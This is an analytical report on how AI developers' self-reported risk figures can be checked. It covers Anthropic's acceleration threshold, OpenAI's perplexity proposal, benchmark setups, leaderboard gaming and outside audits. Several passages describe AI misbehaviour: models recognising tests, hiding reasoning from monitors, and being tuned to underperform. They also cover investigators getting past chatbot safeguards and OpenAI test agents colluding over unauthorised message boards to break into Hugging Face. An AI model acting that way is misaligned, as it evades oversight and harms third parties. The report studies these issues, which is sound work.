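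As Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public during these weeks, it revised what it told investors about the threshold. In its original filing on October 26, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. In an amendment on November 2, it admitted that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Three days later METR published its assessment. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold, based on her reading of the assessment and the policy. On November 10 Anthropic filed a second amendment, stating that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

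| Date in 2026 | Source | Estimate or verdict |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic's risk report | Risk from automated research is very low |
| August | Anthropic's risk report | Acceleration of less than 2 times |
| Before November 5 | Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 system cards | At least 1.5 times; about 1.7 times |
| November 2 | Anthropic's amended filing | Anthropic may soon meet the threshold |
| November 5 | METR's assessment | 1.9 times (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
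| November 9 | Mythos 5.2 system card | This model does not meet the threshold, but the assessment is uncertain |
| November 10 | Anthropic's second amended filing | Anthropic has met the threshold, based on expected progress |

As Zinner points out, the last two statements can both be true even though they look contradictory. The system card assessed a single model, while the filing assessed where the company's research was heading. The verdict still depended on the policy's wording. If the policy had said only "observe" instead of "observe or expect", Anthropic could have used the same data to report that it had not met the threshold.

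Including expectations makes sense because a benchmark trend shows an acceleration only after the research behind it has taken place, so a company that waits for clear results may act too late. But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR had seen forecasts for a future model, but the redactions prevented it from describing them.

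Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop training, because version 3.0 of the policy had removed the automatic pause. Under the policy's plans for this stage, Anthropic aims to record all critical AI development activity and use AI to look for suspicious behavior by employees and AI systems, a state it calls "eyes on everything". It also plans ambitious security research and more systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

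The outcome fits the idea that a developer reports risk more candidly when less depends on the answer, as German banks did when their estimates did not affect their capital. One case cannot confirm this, and the sale of shares gave Anthropic other reasons to disclose. A company that misleads investors in such a filing can face lawsuits, and some investors may welcome news that its research is speeding up. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so someone who followed only the company's safety publications could easily have missed that it had met one of its most important thresholds.

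### How well a model predicts text

On November 22, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The proposal concerned models' capabilities, regardless of how those capabilities arose. Pachocki wants developers to compare their models by log-perplexity and agree on limits that rely partly on that measure.

Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads a text one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its log-perplexity is

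−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*.

A model that assigned probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10% to three successive tokens would have a log-perplexity of (0.11 + 0.69 + 2.30) / 3, or about 1.03. A perfect predictor would score 0. Developers also call this measure pretraining loss because they try to reduce it during pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast collection of text.

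OpenAI published figures for its models going back to GPT-3.5. The middle column below shows each figure as the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model assigned to the correct next token.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What Pachocki associates with this level |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
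| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Further transformative capabilities, not yet known |

Small improvements in prediction thus accompanied large changes in what the models could do. Pachocki emphasizes that nobody knew in advance which ability would appear at which level, and he expects the same of the next level. He therefore wants developers to commit not to cross a common limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. The limits would be based on perplexity and other measurements. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not propose a first limit or a date.

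Unlike the compute thresholds in California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, log-perplexity still reflects a model's improvement when developers achieve it with less computing power. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus made this point in a personal capacity, but doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure for a limit.

### Weaknesses of perplexity

Pachocki himself lists four weaknesses. One is that developers use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. OpenAI's published figures measure how well its models predict its own internal code. He chose that test because OpenAI relies on it most, but he acknowledges that it is a poor measure of older models such as GPT-3 because of their training data.

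The way a model divides text into tokens also affects its score. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the negative logarithms add up to 800 for each. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 0.89. That difference is larger than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI changed its method of dividing text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for this.

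With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft ran its model MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's test text and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819. This figure can be compared directly with OpenAI's because both companies divide text into tokens in the same way. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, said that other developers might need to measure prediction per byte of text rather than per token, and to use different test texts, because Microsoft's access to OpenAI's text was a special case.

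Pachocki also concedes that perplexity does not directly correspond to any task people care about, and that nobody knows its lowest possible value. Part of any text is inherently unpredictable. If that part contributes 0.60 to the score, a model that improves from 0.80 to 0.70 has removed half of its avoidable error, and improving to 0.65 would remove half of the rest. As models approach the minimum, smaller changes in the score may therefore mean larger gains in ability, which would make a limit harder to set in advance.

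His remaining concession, the most damaging, is that a model can become much more capable after pretraining without any improvement in log-perplexity, for instance when reinforcement learning teaches it to reason at length before it answers. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's own figures changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, even though the models improved greatly.

### A limit that stops the wrong model

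Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4, in the article that also covered Claude's training compute. He published the company's pretraining figures and used them to argue that pretraining loss is not an adequate limit. IT之家 reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.6 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but their AECI scores were 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan found a similar pattern in OpenAI's models.

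Suppose developers had agreed not to train a model with a log-perplexity below 0.88, or alternatively not to build one with an AECI score above 145:

| Model | Log-perplexity | AECI | Perplexity limit of 0.88 | AECI limit of 145 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | Within the limit | Within the limit |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Beyond the limit | Within the limit |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | Within the limit | Within the limit |
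| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Within the limit | Beyond the limit |

The perplexity limit would stop GPT-4.5 and allow o3, although o3 scores 12 points higher on AECI. The AECI limit would stop o3 and allow GPT-4.5. A stricter perplexity limit would not solve the problem. To stop o3 but allow GPT-4o, developers would have to set the limit at about 0.903 and reliably measure a difference of roughly 0.002, even though the two models are 22 AECI points apart.

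Stopping GPT-4.5 would not necessarily have been a mistake. Pachocki distinguishes between the abilities that pretraining creates and the later work that brings them out. A developer could take a strong pretrained model and add the kind of reinforcement learning that made o3 so capable. A limit on pretraining would prevent this before anyone knew what the resulting model could do, whereas the AECI can only measure a model after that training is complete.

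Kaplan also concedes that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who monitor the written reasoning see less of it. This strengthens OpenAI's case. Claude Mythos 5.1 was also better than earlier models at controlling the content of its written reasoning when told to. The AECI does not measure this danger. Kaplan thinks developers can still detect specific misconduct, such as escapes from a test environment, if they make separate monitoring models more capable as the monitored models grow.

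Kaplan presents other evidence that more pretraining does not simply mean more risk. In Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behavior, where a lower score is better, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and the still larger Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. But he cautions that models are also getting better at recognizing evaluations, which makes these results harder to interpret.

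Kaplan warns that developers could manipulate pretraining loss once limits depended on it, in line with Goodhart's law. They could also shift effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue a high score by unwanted means. He prefers to combine capability benchmarks after training, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, tracking of AI R&D acceleration, external auditors inside the companies, and a delay before a developer uses a new model to build the next one.

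The same warning applies to the benchmarks. Anthropic chooses which ones go into the AECI, its own index. If a legal limit depended on the score, developers would have reason to train their models less on the tested tasks, or to make them underperform. Kaplan's central point does not depend on the AECI, since OpenAI's published figures also indicate that models improved for years without much change in perplexity. But the exact ranking in his comparison does depend on the index, and outsiders would need the internal benchmarks to reproduce that ranking.

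Pachocki published the weaknesses along with the figures, at some commercial cost, so OpenAI's proposal is not an example of a company hiding a danger behind a convenient metric. It does show that the choice of metric can reverse a conclusion even when everyone accepts the measurements, and that honest experts at two companies can disagree about which metric to use. Anthropic's case more strongly supports the premise that outsiders cannot correct for a developer's choices by themselves, because nobody who read "less than a factor of 2" in August could have worked out that the private figures implied 1.97.

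Yet outsiders could criticize both companies only because the companies had disclosed so much. METR needed Anthropic's cooperation to compare the private evidence with the public report, Zinner could follow the change of verdict through successive filings, and Kaplan used OpenAI's figures to argue against OpenAI's proposal. The disclosures gave critics something specific to dispute, but they didn't impose a limit on either company.

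## How a reported risk figure can be tested

METR could check Anthropic's figures because the company opened its records. Banking, car regulation, medicine and accounting have more routine ways to test a company's own figures, and some work even when the company keeps using its own method. Most would need changes before they could reveal much about dangerous AI capabilities.

### Backtesting a bank's risk model

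Backtesting compares a bank's value-at-risk (VaR), which the bank can choose how to calculate, with the losses its trades then make, which are outside its control. The procedure dates from the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), and the current version is in the Committee's *Internal models approach*.

An exception is a day on which losses exceed the VaR. An accurate 99% VaR should have about 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days, or about a year. The bank counts exceptions once using its actual results and once using the results it would have had if it had kept the previous evening's positions. The second count leaves out trades made during the day, which the VaR does not cover. The higher count applies. A day without data also counts as an exception, so missing records cannot lower the count.

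Up to four exceptions bring no penalty. With five to nine, the supervisor raises the multiplier that sets the bank's required capital from 1.5 to between 1.70 and 1.92. With ten or more, the supervisor presumes that the model is faulty, raises the multiplier to 2 and may forbid the bank to use the model. (The multiplier of at least 3 under the older rules applied to a different measure of loss.)

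If each day has a probability *p* of an exception, the chance of exactly *k* exceptions in 250 independent days is

C(250, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* days out of 250. For an accurate model, *p* is 0.01 and the chances of zero to four exceptions add up to 89.2%. The supervisor thus penalizes a bank with an accurate model in 10.8% of years. The other rows below follow from the probabilities in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

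| Share of days on which losses stay within the VaR | Expected exceptions | 0 to 4: accepted | 5 to 9: more capital | 10 or more: presumed faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 10 | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

If daily results follow a normal distribution, a model that covers only 97% of days understates VaR by about 19%, close to the 20% that Begley and colleagues estimated for banks short of capital. A bank using that model would pass in about one year out of eight. A bank whose model covers 98% of days, and so understates VaR by 12%, would pass in 44% of years.

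The Basel Committee says it uses three zones because no single cut-off keeps both kinds of error low. More data would help, but 1,000 days of it would take four years to collect. With that much data, a supervisor that rejected models with 15 or more exceptions would wrongly reject about 8% of accurate models and accept about 10% of those with 98% coverage.

Under the rule, a trading desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level must calculate its capital with the regulators' standard formula. So a company-defined metric can support enforceable limits if outcomes are frequent enough to test it and a regulator has a substitute ready in case it fails.

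### Three thousand clean trials

Outcomes do not arrive often enough for catastrophes. Suppose an event has probability *p* in each trial and has not occurred in *n* independent trials. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*.

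When a series of trials produces no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about three divided by the number of trials, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 250 trials without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 1.2%. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 such trials. The limit for American airliners is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and demonstrating that by testing would take about three billion hours without a failure. Aircraft manufacturers therefore have to rely on analysis for such figures, and the analysis depends on assumptions, such as Boeing's assumption that 737 MAX pilots would respond to a flight control malfunction within four seconds.

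What counts as a trial of an AI model is unclear. If a trial is a year of public use, nobody will ever observe 3,000 trials of one model. If it is a conversation, a popular model might have a billion within months, and a record with no catastrophes would put the rate below 3 per billion conversations. But another billion conversations at that rate would bring three catastrophes on average. This holds for a record of any length, because *n* further trials at a rate of 3/*n* produce three events on average.

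Most conversations are also irrelevant because the user is not trying to build a weapon and the model has no opportunity to escape control. Developers replace their models every few months, and an old model's record is weak evidence about a more capable successor.

Outsiders could still backtest a developer's forecasts of more frequent failures. A developer might predict how often users will get past a model's safeguards in the next three months, or how often its AI agents will take an action they were told to avoid. An outsider with access to the logs could then compare the forecasts with the counts. If the forecasts were repeatedly too low, that would be a good reason to distrust the developer's estimate of a rare disaster. Accurate forecasts would be weaker evidence for the estimate, because a catastrophe may happen differently from the small failures.

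### Repeating the company's test

A regulator that cannot wait for outcomes can repeat the test itself. American carmakers run most emissions tests on their own vehicles, but under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Confirmatory certification testing*, the EPA can demand any test vehicle and choose where to test it, including at the manufacturer's facility with equipment the manufacturer must supply. When the EPA retests a car, its result becomes the official data. A manufacturer that wants another test must request it before removing the car.

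In audits of production cars, the agency normally accepts a manufacturer's test results. If its own tests disagree with them substantially, it stops accepting the manufacturer's data, so a discrepancy on a few cars can end the company's right to supply the figures.

EPA defines the method for testing fuel economy and confirms about 15% of all results, according to its *Fuel Economy and EV Range Testing*. If a check shows that a figure is too high, the manufacturer has to correct the window sticker that buyers see. EPA's *Fuel Economy Label Updates* has entries for Volkswagen, BMW, Mercedes, Ford, Hyundai and Kia.

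If the agency picked its 15% at random, a manufacturer that inflated the figure for one car would have a 15% chance of a retest. If it inflated the figures for ten cars, the chance that the agency would retest at least one of them would be 80% (1 − 0.85¹⁰). Partial checking therefore works best against companies with many products. AI developers release only a few frontier models a year, so an agency with enough staff could repeat the main tests on all of them.

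Repeating a fixed, well-known test exposes invented or careless results, but it does not expose a product tuned to pass that test, as Volkswagen's cars were. Repeating an AI test is also difficult because the tester has to decide how to connect the model to the tasks, and this choice can affect the result more than anything else.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize, shows the effect clearly. An AI model plays small turn-based games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by exploring. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two ways of running the benchmark. In the standard setup, every developer's model gets the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup uses features that OpenAI built for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests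 and condense long histories.

| OpenAI model | Standard setup, best score | Adapted setup, best score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 54.9% | 98.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The figures for the two newer models come from an ARC Prize announcement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The adapted run of GPT-6.2 Astra cost $4,100 and the standard run $24,200, so OpenAI did not get the higher score by spending more on computing. Both runs used the same model, and only the software around it differed.

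ARC Prize started to report both results after a dispute. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8% in the official setup. OpenAI then announced a score of 38.3% with its own settings, which put the model ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%. OpenAI's run may have used different tasks, so the comparison is rough. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet does not allow software built to solve this particular benchmark. He accepts general settings that any customer can use, even if they differ between developers, as long as the settings and the cost are reported.

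OpenAI wanted the higher score. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts that OpenAI cited the 99.9% when it declared that artificial general intelligence had arrived, although ARC Prize said the result did not prove this. In a test of hacking or weapons knowledge, a developer that wanted to avoid a threshold would prefer the lower score. If the threshold were 80%, GPT-6.2 Astra would be well below it in one setup and well above it in the other, and the developer could defend the lower-scoring setup as the neutral choice.

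An outside tester could make the same mistake unintentionally. A tester who ran only the standard setup would have scored GPT-6.2 Astra 30 points below what customers can get from it. A confirmatory test for dangerous capabilities would therefore have to use the strongest setup that a capable attacker could assemble, and the tester would often need the developer's help to build it. Publishing a second result from a common setup, as ARC Prize does, would let readers compare developers.

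### Counting every attempt

Repeating a test does not help much if the company ran it many times and published the best result. Medical journals responded by requiring researchers to register trials in advance. Most AI leaderboards have no such rule, and the effects are visible on the best-known one, Chatbot Arena (now called Arena). Its users enter a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score.

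Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combined data on about two million of these votes. They found that in the period before Llama 4's release, Meta tested 27 private variants and Google tested 10. Meta had another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for image tasks. Developers did not have to publish the scores of variants they dropped. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with both companies. The researchers disclose that their interest began when they thought Arena was showing a Cohere model to users too rarely.

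They also submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. This is correct, but a developer can exploit that noise by submitting many variants. The margins were about 21 points either way. If they are 95% margins, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. Arena's estimate of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each is lower but compatible, because more votes make each score less noisy. The simulated gains in *The Leaderboard Illusion* deserve less weight. The paper reports about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage but about 50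 points for 20 in another, and Arena objects that the researchers chose the spread of scores arbitrarily.

The variants of one model are not independent attempts, since they tend to get the same questions wrong. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 related variants count as between 5 and 19 independent ones, depending on how alike they are. Outsiders know neither the number of variants nor their similarity, so Yang and Chen instead ask how many hidden attempts it would take to make a published lead meaningless. On another ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, they examined 394 leads of one model over the next. Of these, 391 were too small to be meaningful even if each developer had tried only once. One of the remaining three would become meaningless if the developer had tried three or more variants.

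Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit private variants, for instance to three at a time. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows several private variants, but instead marks the winner's score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in after the public release. The new votes remove the effect of luck because they outweigh the lucky votes. However, a developer keeps any advantage it gained by fitting its model to Arena's users, and the public still does not learn how many variants there were.

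A developer testing for dangerous capabilities could declare its tests, setups, number of runs and threshold before testing begins, and then report every run. A low score would be more informative if readers knew it was the only one. When setups give different scores, the highest is usually the relevant one, because an attacker can also try several setups.

Such a register would be easier to cheat than the medical one. A drug trial is hard to run in secret because it needs patients and hospitals, but a developer can run an AI test overnight on its own computers and register it the next morning after seeing the result. An outside body could prevent this by keeping the test questions secret and running every attempt on its own system. Arena collects every vote on its own platform, so it knows how many variants each developer tested there, though its readers do not. But it does not keep the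 questions secret, because it shares conversations from these tests with the developers.

### Putting the company's figure beside a standard one

American companies often report "adjusted" earnings, a figure they define themselves by leaving out costs they consider untypical. The Securities and Exchange Commission allows this, but since 2003 its Regulation G has required a company that publishes such a figure to also publish the closest figure under standard accounting rules and a reconciliation showing how to calculate one from the other.

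Suppose a company announces adjusted earnings of $35 million. Its reconciliation starts from a loss of $30 million under the standard accounting rules, then adds back $25 million for the declining value of its equipment and $40 million for shares it gave to employees. The company may have good reasons for both adjustments. An investor who thinks that paying employees in shares is a real cost can subtract the $40 million and get a loss of $5 million.

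An AI equivalent could use the earlier example of a model that solves 40 of 100 hacking tasks with one attempt and no tools, and 60 with ten attempts and a code editor. If the second setup were the official standard, the developer could still headline the 40, but it would have to publish this too:

| | Tasks solved out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Developer's figure: one attempt, no tools | 40 |
| Added by allowing ten attempts | +12 |
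| Added by also providing a code editor | +8 |
| Standard figure | 60 |

The order in which the tester makes the changes affects the size of each of the two additions but not their total. Accounting items do not have this problem.

Reconciliation would be especially useful when a company changes its method. JPMorgan's new risk model halved the reported VaR of one unit overnight, and investors would have noticed the change if the bank had published both figures in April 2012. An AI developer that replaces a test or redefines a threshold could apply the old and new versions to the same model and publish both results.

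It would also help with safeguards. A model may score low on a weapons test because it lacks the knowledge, or because it has the knowledge and refuses to share it. In the second case, the danger returns if someone gets past the refusals. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) tested four models that are now outdated. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70 to 75% of questions about potentially dangerous chemistry, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with less than 15%. Bowen and colleagues argue that developers should report results both before and after safeguards are added, and that government testers should have access to the version without safeguards.

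All this assumes a standard figure, and accounting has one only because an outside board writes the rules and auditors check that companies follow them. Nothing comparable exists for AI risk. The closest candidates are indexes that combine many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method behind Epoch AI's index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

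A general index would be a poor standard for a particular danger, however. Ho and colleagues assume that one number can represent a model's capabilities, and acknowledge that this is not really true. Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than the index predicted and worse on one that involves images. A model could have an average index score and still be exceptionally good at biology. The newest and hardest benchmarks matter most for frontier models, but the method's estimates are least certain for these because few models have done well on them. Regulators would probably need a separate standard for each danger, with harder tasks every year or so. They could not yet write one for loss of control, because in Cotra's view there is no settled way to measure it.

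### Weak elicitation and test recognition

AI tests are also limited, far more than tests of cars or bank portfolios, by what the tester manages to bring out. At the same low reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup and 98.0% in an adapted setup. A low score is therefore only a minimum for a model's ability. The gap between a model's test score and what it can do in use can widen after release, as users find better prompts or build better tools, even though the model itself has not changed.

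Weak elicitation can also make an independent check falsely reassuring. If the developer makes little effort to draw out what the model can do, and the outside tester, who has less time and knows the model less well, tries no harder, their results will agree and both will be too low. Agreement between two emissions tests is much better evidence, because a car's emissions don't depend on how hard the tester tries to elicit them. Testers can reduce the problem by reporting how much effort they made, trying several setups, and repeating the tests when better methods appear.

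An AI model may also recognize that it is being tested. If it then behaves differently than in ordinary use, the result describes only its behavior in tests. More runs do not correct this error because it is the same in every run, and registration and a common scale do not correct it either. An independent tester has the same problem as the developer if the model recognizes both their tests.

Backtesting is least affected, because it uses records of what a model did in real use. It works only if failures happen often enough to be counted and someone outside the company can see the logs.

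## Who checks AI developers, and whether their findings have consequences

Outside testing makes AI safer only if somebody acts on what the testers find. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for signs of such action. They found no specific and proportionate public response from the company to 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk.

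### From 1,120 findings to 25 responses

The researchers collected 449 reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation organizations published on frontier AI models between March 2023 and August 2026. They then narrowed the findings in several steps.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| All findings in the 449 reports | 1,120 |
| Bad test results for an identifiable model or developer, on a hazard that developers' own safety frameworks recognize | 211 |
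| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Findings with a specific, proportionate and public company response | 25 |

A response counted only if the company documented a specific remedy, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Suppose a university team finds a phrase that makes a model give advice on weapons. If the company blocks the phrase and credits the team, the study counts a response. If it blocks the phrase but announces only that it has improved its safeguards, the study counts no response, just as if the company had done nothing. The 86% therefore includes both findings that companies ignored and findings that they acted on without saying so.

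A company can have good reasons for not saying that an outside finding led to a change. A detailed account of a fix may show attackers where to look next, or the company may have found the weakness before the outsiders did. Crediting the outsiders can also overstate their influence if the company had already planned the change. The true share of findings that led to action is probably higher than 14%, but nobody outside the companies can say how much higher.

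OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, about a July 2026 hacking incident, says that an outside assessment "informed its own analysis". This acknowledgment is vague and would not count as a response, because it names no remedy.

The study used developers' own frameworks to decide what counts as a hazard. This makes it harder for a company to dismiss the findings as irrelevant, because the industry itself described these dangers. But the study leaves out any danger the frameworks omit, so the companies' choice of what to measure affected even this outside count.

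Governments did not often act on the findings either. The Belfer Center researchers found some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action. The 40 could include cases where officials only took note of a result.

The researchers also compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance. They concluded that AI companies might respond more consistently if evaluation came with formal mechanisms like those in these industries: a right of access, a duty to respond and fix the problem, a check on the fix, and later follow-up. For example, when the EPA retests a car, its result replaces the manufacturer's, whereas an AI evaluator who finds a weakness can usually only report it. Because the comparison is between institutions, it does not show how often food or drug companies would have responded to similar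 findings without legal pressure.

### Access on the developer's terms

*FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, distinguishes between evaluations by the developer, by a contractor and by an independent party. Much of what companies call third-party testing falls between contracted and independent work. Developers hold the data, logs and model access that evaluators need. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), developers therefore largely control what evaluators assess, who does the work, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results.

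Evaluators may have to give up the freedom to publish in order to test a model before its release. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI required those who tested GPT-5 before release to sign a nondisclosure agreement and get approval to publish. Outsiders who tested the released model on their own could publish without asking OpenAI. OpenAI could therefore control the publication of pre-release findings, which are the most useful because the company can still delay the model.

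The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, avoided this problem by testing without asking for permission. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that GAO investigators covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in spring 2026. In less than 12 hours, they got past the safeguards on all four and assembled largely viable plans for a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid, using outside sources as well as the chatbots' answers. But they saw only what a customer sees, and the GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistically significant results or comparisons between the products. The companies sent written replies about their work on safeguards. Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the tests, promised a hearing on AI risks.

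METR has more access than the GAO and is more financially independent than a contractor. It is funded by donations, plus a small income from advising the European AI Office. It accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. But it does accept "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models, and the companies have to agree to the terms on which it works with them.

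### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the investigation.

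OpenAI chose the period the investigators could examine, June 26 to July 13. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. The questions did not cover how the behavior arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI has said its agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May and continued to compromise the company's systems after July 13, but both matters were outside the agreed scope.

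The first visit, which was supposed to be the only one, lasted two days. The investigators worked from about 285 records of agents' actions and reasoning that OpenAI had selected. After they noted gaps in their early drafts, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more records, about 1,300 in all. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the model mainly responsible for the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated that model and closed it to its own researchers too.

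According to The Decoder, METR says an investigator of such an incident should be able to run every model involved, read complete records, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behavior. At OpenAI, METR could interview staff and read most of the relevant records.

METR estimates that the investigators used about $400,000 in free OpenAI credits, mostly because the records were too long for three people to read. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol analyze the records and checked as much of its work as they could. Some of the agents that had used the message board ran on the same model. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI was the subject of the inquiry, supplied its main tool and sponsored its computing.

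OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 quotations in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. They said that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

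METR also disclosed that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident, and that this affected some of their decisions in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their claims and conclusions. Still, an evaluator that needs another invitation has a reason to be accommodating even if it isn't paid.

### Who would pick, pay and judge

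In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess particular systems. At Level 2, auditors see more non-public information, take less on the company's word and assess the whole company, including models it uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

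Audits at Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At Level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the developer. A competent, honest audit at a lower level can therefore fail to detect that a developer is concealing evidence.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose metrics and criteria instead of checking the ones a company selected. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", whose standards would need government approval, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Audit findings would lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer held, for example after a major change to a model. Several of the paper's contributors work for organizations that evaluate AI, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would gain from more auditing.

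*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evaluators work inside the company continuously, with the access of an employee who does similar work, and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer could remove narrowly defined sensitive information from the reports, but not findings it disliked. In March 2026 a METR employee tried a limited version at Anthropic, spending three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators.

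California has passed a law on who may do such work. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026, along with a companion law, AB 1405, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because national and international standards were still developing and California's might conflict with them.

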